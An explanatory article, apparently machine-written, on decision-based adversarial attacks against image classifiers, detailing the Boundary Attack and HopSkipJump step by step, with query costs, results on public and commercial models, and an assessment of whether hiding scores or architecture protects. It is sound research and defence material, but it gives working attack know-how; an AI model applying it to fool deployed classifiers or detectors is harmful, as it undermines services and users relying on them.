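# Decision-based attacks on image classifiers, and what hiding a model's outputs and architecture does for defence

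## What an attacker of an image classifier can see

A decision-based attack fools an image classifier by sending it pictures and using only the labels it returns. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and names what is in it, such as "tabby cat", "fire engine" or "stop sign". In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) identified these attacks as a category and introduced the Boundary Attack, the first that worked on large networks and natural photographs. They argued that a label is often all an outsider gets, because companies that run classifiers rarely disclose the numbers behind an answer, let alone the network that computed them. Some defenders count this secrecy as protection. How much it protects a classifier depends on what an attacker could do with each piece of withheld information.

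### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three brightness values, for red, green and blue. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled in a thousand classes. Networks trained on it usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Such a list is a vector, a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Researchers commonly scale each number to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, spaced 1/255 apart on this scale.

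Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as a function F that turns the image vector x into one number per class. The network first computes raw numbers called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to 1. Logits and probabilities both count as scores. The label is the class with the highest score, C(x) = argmax F(x). For a classifier with a thousand classes, this last step reduces a thousand scores to one class name and discards nearly all the information in them.

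The decision boundary is the set of images at which the label switches from one class to another. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, define it through the gap between the best rival class and the original class c*:

S(x′) = max F_c(x′) over all c ≠ c*, minus F_c*(x′)

The image keeps its label when S is negative and gets a different one when S is positive, so the boundary lies where S = 0. Suppose a photograph scores 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for fox, so that S = −0.15. A slight change to the pixels moves the scores to 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, which raises S to −0.01. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change nearly worked, but one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times, because the label reveals the sign of S but not its size.

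### Small changes and wrong labels

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change a network's prediction by altering a test image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The same images often fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training data, so keeping a network secret does not guarantee that it is safe.

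Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the number of inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker raises each value by a tiny amount ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With n = 150,528, ε = 1/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 5.9. Adding that to one class's logit multiplies the odds of the class by roughly 365, although no pixel value has moved by more than one storage step. Real networks are not linear, but the paper argued that they behave linearly enough for the explanation to apply. It showed that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, changed its label for a photograph with an ε of 0.007, the smallest step of an 8-bit image on that network's scale.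 Theoretical work extending this explanation continued in 2026 with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, which covers convolutional networks, long the standard design for images.

Random noise of the same size does very little, because its helpful and unhelpful changes mostly cancel out. The attacker therefore needs to know which way to push each of the 150,528 values.

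Papers measure the size of the push, called the perturbation size, in two main ways. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. In an image of four grey pixels, raising each pixel by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distance of √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03. Raising only one pixel, by 0.06, gives the same ℓ2 distance but an ℓ∞ distance of 0.06. The two measures can differ much more on a full-size image. If all 150,528 values change by one storage step, the ℓ∞ distance is only 0.004, but the ℓ2 distance is about 1.5. Switching a single value from fully off to fully on gives a smaller ℓ2 distance of 1.0.

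Neither number captures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measures human perception perfectly. Papers also report these distances differently. For example, Brendel and colleagues give the median squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, so readers must convert their figures before comparing them with plain ℓ2 distances.

To interpret an attack's success rate, one also needs to know the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack seeks a label chosen in advance, such as "dog" for the cat photograph. The untargeted goal is easier because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker could reach it by running a targeted attack towards every other class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

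### Levels of access

A query is one input sent to the target classifier and the answer received. What the answer contains decides which attacks are possible.

| What the attacker has | Reply to the cat photograph | Attack this allows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, with gradients | Any number inside the network | Gradient-based ("white-box") |
| Scores for every class | cat 0.55, dog 0.40, fox 0.05 | Score-based |
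| The top k labels, with or without scores | cat 0.55, dog 0.40; or just "cat, dog" | Score-based attacks adapted to partial answers |
| The top label | cat | Decision-based |
| No answers | None | Transfer |

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, how much a score rises when that value rises slightly. An attacker can use it to decide which way to change each pixel, and anyone who has the weights can compute it. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate it by making small changes to the image and measuring how the scores change. Small changes to an ordinary photograph don't help an attacker who sees only labels, because they alter the label only near the decision boundary, so this attacker must first find the boundary.

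*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) separates two kinds of answer that contain several labels. Some classifiers return scores for only a few top classes, as Google's Cloud Vision service did, with scores that did not add up to one. Others return labels without scores, as Google Photos did. An ordered list of labels still gives an attacker more information than a single label, because an attacker who wants "dog" can see it move from fifth place to second.

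The attacker at the bottom of the table cannot test anything beforehand. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey that sorts 164 attacks by their assumptions, gives the example of someone writing malware to evade a detector they cannot query. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) calls this attacker "blind". Such an attacker usually relies on a transfer attack, making the adversarial example on a substitute model they have full access to and then sending it to the target. Suya and colleagues found only one attack that needs no answers from the target, no other model and no data. It works by manipulating the frequencies in an image.

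An attacker who sees scores as well as labels can ignore the scores and run a decision-based attack, so the extra information should never hurt. Yet published attacks that use scores can do worse than those that use only the label. In their survey, Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to the case in which the model returns only the top label's score. With 100,000 queries per image for a targeted attack, it beat the previous best attack for that case but did worse than SignFlip, which uses the label alone. Only one earlier attack had been designed for partial scores, and Suya and colleagues suspect that the problem is technically difficult as well as neglected. Weak results at some level of access may reflect how little work has gone into it.

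Researchers also disagree about which level of access is realistic. Chen and colleagues call label-only access the most practical threat, while Suya and colleagues think deployed services are most likely to return partial scores. Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, choose an attacker who makes no queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) chooses one who sees both scores and labels. Commercial services differ enough that each of these views is probably right for some of them.

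### Outputs, internals and identity

A defender can hide a model's outputs by restricting its answers. The defender can also hide the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and its identity (which public model it is or derives from).

A service can hide its model's outputs and architecture independently. It might return all thousand scores from a private network, or only a label from a network that anyone can download. An attacker who learns which unmodified public model a service runs can download its architecture and weights and compute gradients directly, so a label-only interface no longer limits them. If the company has trained the public model further on its own data, knowing the original model gives the attacker the architecture and probably a close substitute, but not the exact weights.

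Such borrowing is common. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. According to a copy hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, organisations often train open-source architectures on additional data of their own, and an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic substitute. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also describes a growing reliance on pretrained models in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It uses the term "grey-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights.

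### What "black-box" leaves unsaid

Most papers call an attack "black-box" when the attacker cannot see inside the model, but the term blurs nearly all of these distinctions. Ilyas and colleagues define black-box access as seeing the probability of every class. *Blocking Transferability* uses the term for an attacker who can query for labels, and Demontis and colleagues use it for one who cannot query at all. NIST calls both score-based and decision-based attacks black-box. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls every attack that uses queries "grey-box" and keeps "black-box" for transfer attacks. A defence that "resists black-box attacks" may have been tested against any of these. Brendel and colleagues made the same complaint about "oracle attack", another term used at the time, and sorted attacks by the information they use: gradients, scores, a substitute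 model or the final decision.

Chen and colleagues class transfer attacks as decision-based because they need no scores. This can cause confusion, since a transfer attack may send the target nothing before the finished image. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) gives this lack of prior queries as the reason transfer attacks attract so much research. Other transfer attacks do query the target, because the attacker trains the substitute model on its answers. Query limits can obstruct these attacks, but not those that use a downloaded substitute.

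### The claim that hiding protects

Security guidance gives the case for hiding some official backing. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends rounding, coarsening or removing confidence values, on the ground that this makes attacks "harder, slower, and less reliable". MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* warns that class scores which users do not need may help an adversary find a model's weaknesses. Extended to architecture and identity, the argument has four premises:

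1. Attacks on image classifiers need certain information.
2. Withholding that information raises the cost of an attack.
3. The defender can keep the information secret.
4. The added cost is large enough to matter to the attackers in question.

If any of these premises fails, so does the conclusion that hiding protects the classifier. An attacker needs some information to make many small changes to an image add up to a wrong label, but the Boundary Attack needed only labels, which a working classifier can hardly withhold from its users. Early evidence suggests that hiding scores forces an attacker to make more queries. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet network, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries when they could see all the scores and 2.7 million when they could see only the top label, though later label-only attacks need far fewer.

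Secrecy is a less reliable defence. OWASP acknowledges that attackers can estimate hidden confidence values by submitting slight variations of an image and checking whether the answer changes. It does not list hiding confidence or limiting query rates as controls against transfer attacks, since neither interferes with a search that the attacker runs on a substitute model. Whether the number of queries is an obstacle depends largely on how fast the attacker can send them. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours, compared with about five years at one query a minute.

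## The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues presented the Boundary Attack in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Most earlier label-only attacks applied to much simpler classifiers, such as linear ones. An attacker could also shift a photograph's pixel values in a random direction until its label changed, but this required changes orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks.

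Nearly all earlier attacks began with the original photograph and pushed it towards a wrong label. The Boundary Attack instead starts with an image that already has a wrong label, usually one that looks nothing like the photograph, and brings it closer to the photograph while keeping the label wrong. This suits an attacker who sees only labels, because the search stays close to the decision boundary, where each returned label is informative.

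### How one step works

An untargeted attack starts from random noise, with every pixel value drawn independently. If the classifier gives the noise the same label as the photograph, the attacker draws new noise. A targeted attack can start from any image that the classifier already puts in the target class, even one it labels correctly. For example, an attacker who wants a picture of a cat labelled "dalmatian" can start from a real photograph of a dalmatian.

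Call the original photograph o, the current image x, and the ℓ2 distance between them d. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution, and scale the resulting vector to length δd, where δ is a small fraction.
2. Add this vector to x, then pull the result back onto the sphere of radius d around o. The image has now moved sideways, so it has changed without getting any closer to the photograph.
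3. Move the image towards o by a small fraction ε of the distance, which leaves it at a distance of (1 − ε)d.
4. Query the classifier. If the label is still wrong, the new image replaces x. Otherwise x stays as it was, and the attack returns to the first step.

The attack proposes candidates at random and discards those that fail a test, which is a kind of rejection sampling. It also clips pixel values that leave the permitted range.

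The sideways move does not bring the image closer to the photograph, but it makes later progress possible. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes the regions that contain adversarial examples as often cone-shaped. A good sideways move takes the image deeper into the cone, away from its walls, and leaves room for another step towards the photograph.

### An example in two dimensions

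Suppose an image has only two pixel values, which can be any numbers, so every image is a point on a plane. The original is at (0, 0). Every point whose first coordinate is greater than 1 is adversarial, so the decision boundary is a vertical line. The best possible answer is a point just to the right of (1, 0), at a distance of about 1 from the original. The attack starts at (3, 4), at a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5, with no information about where the line is.

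On a plane, a sideways step moves clockwise or anticlockwise along a circle around the original. This example uses a sideways step 3.16 long (δ ≈ 0.63) and ε = 0.1. Real steps are tiny, but large ones make the arithmetic easier to follow.

Suppose the random draw points clockwise. The sideways move leads to (4.8, 1.4), still at a distance of 5, and the inward move leads to (4.32, 1.26), at a distance of 4.5. The first coordinate is greater than 1, so the label is still wrong and the attack accepts the step.

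If the draw points anticlockwise instead, the sideways move leads to (0, 5) and the inward move to (0, 4.5). The first coordinate is 0, so the classifier returns the original label. The attack rejects the step and stays at (3, 4), having used a query.

The accepted step shortened the distance by only 0.5, but it also gave the attack a better direction. A straight line from (3, 4) to the original crosses the boundary at (1, 1.33), a distance of 1.67 from the original, and an attack that made only inward moves would have got stuck there. The straight line from (4.32, 1.26) crosses at (1, 0.29), a distance of 1.04.

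As the attack nears the best answer, it can make progress only with ever smaller steps. At (1.01, 0), any inward move of more than about 1% crosses the line, and so does any sideways move longer than about 0.14.

### Setting the step sizes

The attack adjusts both δ and ε as it runs. To set δ, it tests the image after the sideways move alone, and makes the inward move only if the label is still wrong. A step tested this way takes one or two queries.

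About half of the sideways moves should stay adversarial. A smooth boundary looks flat up close, and a random move from a point beside a flat boundary is as likely to lead deeper into the adversarial region as out of it. If far fewer than half of the moves succeed, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack reduces δ. If about half or more succeed, it increases δ to move farther with each step. Brendel and colleagues took the idea from trust-region methods, which adjust their step length according to how well a simple local approximation holds.

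The attack adjusts ε by a similar rule, making inward moves smaller when too few succeed and larger when too many do. The boundary typically looks flatter as the image approaches the original, and ε has to shrink for the attack to keep making progress. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

The inventors published their code in Foolbox, a Python library of attacks. In its current version, both fractions start at 0.01, and the attack adjusts them by multiplying or dividing by 1.5. It stops after 25,000 steps by default, or sooner if ε falls below 0.0000001, which takes at least 29 reductions.

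A real decision boundary is curved, so the attack may converge to an adversarial image that is not the closest one. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one photograph. Five runs ended in one place and five in another, where the ℓ2 distance from the original was about 1.5 times as large. They considered this stable because the random starting image had little effect beyond determining which of the two places a run reached.

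### What the attack needs

The attacker must have three things:

- **A yes-or-no answer to each query.** The attack uses only whether the image is still adversarial. Any label gives that answer, and so does any other test with two outcomes, such as whether the original class has dropped out of a list of five.
- **One starting image.** Random noise is normally enough for an untargeted attack, and a single image of the target class is enough for a targeted one.
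- **Many queries.** The number depends on how small the final change has to be.

The Boundary Attack uses no substitute model and does not need the target model's gradients, scores, architecture or training data, so hiding them does not prevent the attack. A defender can still limit queries or interfere with the model's answers.

The attacker must also be able to submit arbitrary images and get consistent answers. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) found that leading decision-based attacks, including the Boundary Attack, failed when the classifier gave a random wrong answer to one query in twenty. One false "yes" can make the attack accept an image that still has the original label. Brendel and colleagues had expected attacks of this kind to cope with randomness better than others. That expectation also has some support, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then adapted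 HopSkipJump, a later label-only attack, to tolerate such noise, though it needed more queries.

### Results on public networks

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three attacks that use gradients. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image and steps towards the closest class boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches over thousands of iterations for a small change that causes a misclassification.

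The ImageNet test used 250 photographs and three pretrained networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3). The table gives the median squared ℓ2 distance per pixel value for untargeted attacks, in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Attack | Information used | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Gradients | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | Gradients | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
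| Carlini and Wagner | Gradients | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack reached a squared ℓ2 distance of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, between DeepFool's 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and Carlini and Wagner's 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Squaring exaggerates the differences. In plain ℓ2 distance, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 15% larger than DeepFool's. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran with its default settings, so tuning might lower its figure.

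On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, the Boundary Attack found slightly smaller changes than all three rival attacks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it came second to the Carlini and Wagner attack. It also remained effective against defensive distillation, a defence that masks gradients.

Targeted attacks required larger changes. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's median squared distance was 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the Carlini and Wagner attack. Taking square roots, the targeted Boundary Attack changed images by nearly six times as much as the untargeted version did on the same network.

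All the ImageNet distances are extremely small. A value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a typical change of about a twelfth of one step in an 8-bit image. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round most of the changes away, unless they were concentrated in a few pixels. The figures therefore show how close the attack can get to a network's decision boundary when it can submit exact numbers, which an attacker uploading image files cannot do.

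### The cost in queries

Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries per image to get that close, averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50. Each query is a forward pass, which computes a prediction. DeepFool used about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, which compute gradients, and Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack used no backward passes. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service allowed in 2019, the attack would take about 11 hours for one image.

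An attacker who wants only a barely visible change can stop much sooner. In one untargeted run that the paper illustrates, the typical change fell from about 95 brightness levels out of 255 to 6 after 1,828 queries, about 2 after 5,601 and 0.6 after 42,213. In a targeted run that started from a picture of a dalmatian, the image looked clearly like a cat to a person after about 10,000 queries, but the network still labelled it a dalmatian.

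These two runs may have been unusually fast. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. For untargeted attacks, the median ℓ2 distance was 36.9 after 1,000 queries, 32.0 after 5,000 and 2.7 after 20,000. These distances correspond to typical changes of about 24, 21 and 2 brightness levels, so the attack had achieved little on the median photograph by 5,000 queries. For targeted attacks, the median change was still about 27 levels after 20,000 queries.

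Brunner and colleagues got similar results from 1,000 targeted attacks on Inception-v3. They counted an attack as successful if the typical change was below about 13 levels. The original Boundary Attack succeeded on 3% of images within 1,000 queries, 17% within 5,000 and 33% within 15,000.

### The Clarifai experiment

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet. One recognised more than 500 brands from their logos, and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores for the names it identified, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They cropped each picture to a square, shrank it to 100 × 100 pixels and checked that the model identified it correctly. The attack succeeded if the model then returned a different name or none at all.

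For a few pictures, including the Shell and SAP logos, the attack found changes about as small as those on ImageNet networks. Most changes were far larger, with squared distances per pixel value between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or typical changes of roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels. The researchers said that the noise was slightly noticeable in some pictures and that most were close to indistinguishable from the originals. However, noise of 25 levels spread over a whole picture is usually easy to see.

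The experiment showed that the attack could work on a model the attacker knew almost nothing about. It is weaker evidence of how reliably the attack would work, because the paper shows five pictures per model and gives neither a success rate nor a query count. The goal was also fairly easy. In four of the five brand examples, the model stopped finding a logo, and in the other it mistook the logo for another company's.

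### Why the attack wastes queries

A random direction is a poor guess in a full-size image, which has 150,528 pixel values. If the label depends only on the first coordinate, as in the two-dimensional example, a random step of length 1 changes that coordinate by about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. The rest of the step has no effect on the label. Each accepted sideways move improves the image's position only slightly, so the attack needs a great many of them.

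A rejected step also gives the attack very little information. After one, as *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) points out, the attack must draw new noise and query the model again. Rejections are common because the rule for δ lengthens the sideways steps until about half of them fail.

Yet a rejection is useful for choosing the next step. In the two-dimensional example, the failure at (0, 5) shows that anticlockwise is the wrong way, so the next step should go clockwise. The Boundary Attack instead draws a new direction, with an even chance of choosing anticlockwise again. On a full-size image, if a small sideways step from a point on a nearly flat boundary fails, the opposite step will probably succeed. When both answers are equally likely, a "no" carries as much information as a "yes", but the attack uses its failures only to adjust the step sizes. After a success, it keeps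 the new image but does not favour the direction that led there.

Brendel and colleagues suggested improving the attack by choosing new directions based on recent successes and failures. In 2018 several of them helped run a contest that limited attacks to 1,000 queries per image and used the Boundary Attack as one of the baselines. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) reported in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that the winning entries far outperformed the baselines. The winner of the untargeted track made its adversarial examples on substitute models and used the Boundary Attack only to refine the best one.

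Researchers now treat the original Boundary Attack mainly as a starting point. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) group it with early attacks that sampled almost entirely at random and did not use the results of past queries. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also classes it as random search and contrasts it with attacks that estimate the boundary's orientation. HopSkipJump (Chen and colleagues, 2019) makes that estimate from both "yes" and "no" answers.

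## HopSkipJump: finding a direction from yes-or-no answers

Chen and colleagues presented HopSkipJump, which they had called Boundary Attack++ in an earlier draft, at the 2020 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from an image with a wrong label and works back towards the original photograph. At each point on the decision boundary, HopSkipJump collects labels for a hundred or more slightly altered copies of the image before moving, whereas the Boundary Attack decides whether to move after every one or two labels. HopSkipJump uses these labels to estimate which direction leads across the boundary, then takes one long step that way.

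### One round of the attack

As before, o is the original photograph and x is the current image, and n is the number of pixel values. The function φ gives the answer to a query as +1 or −1. In an untargeted attack, φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is still the original label. In a targeted attack, φ is +1 if the label is the target label and −1 otherwise.

An untargeted attack starts from the photograph mixed with just enough random noise to change its label. A targeted attack starts from an image of the target class. Each round then has three steps:

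1. **Return to the boundary.** The attack runs a binary search along the straight line between the current image and o. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. The search ends with x just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
2. **Estimate a direction.** The attack adds many small random changes to x, one at a time, and queries each result. It reverses the changes that gave φ = −1 and averages them all.
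3. **Step outward.** The attack moves x in the estimated direction by ‖x − o‖/√t, where ‖x − o‖ is the distance to the original and t is the number of the round. If φ is −1 there, it halves the step and tries again, until φ is +1.

The outward step often takes the image farther from the photograph, but it also takes it deeper into the wrong-label region. The next binary search starts from there and can therefore meet the boundary closer to o.

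### The two-dimensional example again

In the earlier example, the original was at (0, 0), the attack started at (3, 4), and every point whose first coordinate exceeded 1 had a wrong label. HopSkipJump first queries the midpoint, (1.5, 2), which has a wrong label. It then queries (0.75, 1), which has the correct label, and (1.125, 1.5), which has a wrong one. The search converges to (1, 1.33), at a distance of 1.67 from the original.

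Suppose the attack now sends four probes, each a short move from (1, 1.33) in one of these directions:

| Direction u | Label | φ | φ × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | Wrong | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | Wrong | +1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | Original | −1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | Original | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The last column averages to (0.7, 0), which points straight across the boundary, although none of the four probes did. The components along the boundary cancel exactly in this column because the example uses convenient numbers, but with random probes they cancel only approximately.

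In the first round, the step length equals the distance to the original, 1.67, so the image moves to (2.67, 1.33). A binary search back towards (0, 0) then finds the boundary at (1, 0.5), at a distance of 1.12. In the second round, a step of 1.12/√2 = 0.79 moves the image to (1.79, 0.5), and the search ends at (1, 0.28), at a distance of 1.04. The nearest boundary point is at a distance of 1, so two rounds have cut the excess distance from 0.67 to 0.04.

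### Why the average points across the boundary

With B probes of length δ, the estimate is

g = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where each u_b is a random direction of length 1. If the boundary near x is flat, one can split each u into a part that points across the boundary and a part that runs along it. Only the part across affects the label. If it points into the wrong-label region, φ is +1 and leaves it alone. If it points back towards the original class, φ is −1 and reverses it. After multiplication by φ, the part across always points the same way, so these parts add up.

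The parts of each probe that run along the boundary do not affect the answer. They are equally likely to point either way, so they tend to cancel as the number of probes grows. This leaves the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which is also the direction of the gradient of S, the best rival class's score minus the original class's score. The labels do not determine the gradient's size, but the attack needs only the direction because it sets its own step length.

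A "no" is therefore as useful as a "yes", which removes one source of waste in the Boundary Attack. But the method works only near the boundary, because elsewhere every probe gets the same answer and the formula returns an average of random directions, which contains no information about the classifier.

Real boundaries curve, and Chen and colleagues' second theorem covers that case. It assumes that x lies exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of S changes at no more than a certain rate, L, as the image changes. Under these conditions, the expected value of the estimate points in nearly the same direction as the true gradient, and the angle between them falls to zero as the probes get shorter. The cosine of the angle, which is 1 for a perfect match, is at least

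1 − (9/8) × (L δ n / ‖∇S(x)‖)²

The length δ appears here multiplied by n, so larger images need shorter probes. Like the Boundary Attack's random steps, a probe runs mostly along the boundary and moves only about δ/√n across it. If the probe is long, a slight bend in the boundary can outweigh that movement and reverse the answer. Only about 1/√n of each probe's length is useful, so in a large image a few misleading answers can distort the average more. Because these two effects multiply, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the guarantee equally strong.

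### Staying close enough to the boundary

Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance between the image and the original, divided by n. For an ImageNet image at an ℓ2 distance of 10, δ is 10/150,528, or about 0.00007. A probe of that length, spread over all the pixel values, typically changes each one by about 1/23,000 of the gap between adjacent values in an 8-bit image. Saving the probe as an ordinary image file would round nearly all of that change away, so an attacker who can upload only such files must use much longer probes than the formula gives.

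Very short probes cause another difficulty. A binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, and if the remaining gap is much wider than the probes' reach, they all get the same answer. Chen and colleagues therefore tie the precision of the search to the length of the probes. For ℓ2 attacks, the search continues until the gap is at most 1/n^1.5 of the length of the line it started on. On ImageNet that fraction is about one in 58 million, which takes 26 halvings. The widest gap this allows is δ/√n, which is also how far a typical probe moves towards or away from the boundary. Even with a gap that wide, about one probe in six lands on the other side if the boundary is flat.

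The answers are then lopsided, so subtracting their mean helps. The attack replaces φ in the formula with φ minus the batch mean, and divides by B − 1 instead of B. Suppose 84 of 100 probes return +1 and 16 return −1, so the mean is 0.68. Each +1 now counts as 0.32 and each −1 as −1.68. The rare answers should count more, here about five times as much, because a probe that crosses the border when few others do gives more information about where the border lies than one that stays on the same side. If all the answers are the same, every term becomes zero.

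This correction leaves the expected estimate unchanged but reduces its random error when the answers are uneven enough, as Chen and colleagues proved in their third theorem. They also tested their settings on CIFAR-10 by comparing estimates with the network's true gradient. On average, their chosen δ gave a better match than values 10 or 100 times larger or smaller. Subtracting the mean helped most when δ was badly chosen.

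### A poor direction can still be useful

The theorem describes only the expected estimate. In a full-size image, an estimate from 100 probes is still nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. For n = 150,528, the useful parts of the probes average about 0.002, while the sideways parts leave a random remainder about 0.1 long, so the estimate's cosine with the gradient is about 0.02. That is ten times better than a single random direction, whose cosine is typically about 0.002. The cosine grows roughly with the square root of the number of probes, and reaching 0.5 would take about 79,000 probes.

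Yet a cosine of 0.02 is enough for fast progress at the start. Suppose the boundary is flat, the photograph lies 0.5 from it, and the current image sits on the boundary at a distance of 40 from the photograph. The first step has length 40 and is mostly sideways, so it moves the image out to a distance of about 57 but only about 0.8 beyond the boundary. Measured perpendicular to the boundary, the image is now 1.3 from the photograph instead of 0.5. The next binary search can therefore pull it more than 60% of the way back to the photograph before the label changes. This leaves it at a distance of about 21, so one round has nearly halved the perturbation.

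Later on, the same step would leave the image farther from the photograph. With the image at a distance of 1 instead of 40, a step of length 1 would go only 0.02 beyond the boundary. The binary search could not make up for the sideways movement, and the image would end at a distance of about 1.36. The attack needs shorter steps and better directions as it approaches the photograph, so HopSkipJump divides the step by √t and increases the number of probes in proportion to √t.

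Chen and colleagues' first theorem gives some support for shrinking the step. It assumes that the attacker knows the exact gradient and divides the step by t raised to a power between ½ and 1. The image then converges to a point where the line to the photograph meets the boundary at a right angle, as it must at the nearest boundary point. Other points can also meet this condition, so HopSkipJump, like the Boundary Attack, may not find the closest adversarial image. In practice, HopSkipJump divides the step by the square root of t, which is at the edge of the range the proof covers, but in tests on CIFAR-10 this worked better than dividing by t, leaving the step undivided or using a constant length.

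### What a query budget buys

In round t, HopSkipJump sends 100√t probes. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the binary search adds about 26 queries and the outward step at least one. The first round therefore uses about 127 queries and the fiftieth about 734, nearly all of them probes. Chen and colleagues allowed at most 25,000 queries in their efficiency tests, which is enough for about 50 rounds. The Boundary Attack could try at least 12,500 steps with the same number of queries.

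The table compares HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test on ResNet-50. It gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original image and the approximate number of rounds HopSkipJump can complete.

| Queries | HopSkipJump rounds | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
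| 5,000 | 16 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

For untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Its median distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, a typical change of about 6 brightness levels out of 255, and 0.84 after 20,000, or about half a level. The Opt Attack, a label-only method that searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, did worse than HopSkipJump at every budget in the table. Its untargeted median after 20,000 queries was 5.26, which was also worse than the Boundary Attack's.

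HopSkipJump also has a version for ℓ∞ distance, which changes every pixel value by the same amount and uses the estimated direction only to decide whether each value goes up or down. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, its median ℓ∞ distance was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.007 after 20,000, or about 15 and 2 brightness levels. The Boundary Attack's medians were 0.262 and 0.030. The comparison favours HopSkipJump, because the Boundary Attack is designed to reduce ℓ2 distance and has no ℓ∞ version.

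The advantage is largest when queries are scarce. On MNIST's handwritten digits, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance after 1,000 queries was 2.46, compared with 6.14 for the Boundary Attack. By 20,000 queries the distances were nearly equal, at 1.48 and 1.50. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still improving when it reached its limit of 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries an attack needs depends on the size of the images and the smoothness of the boundary.

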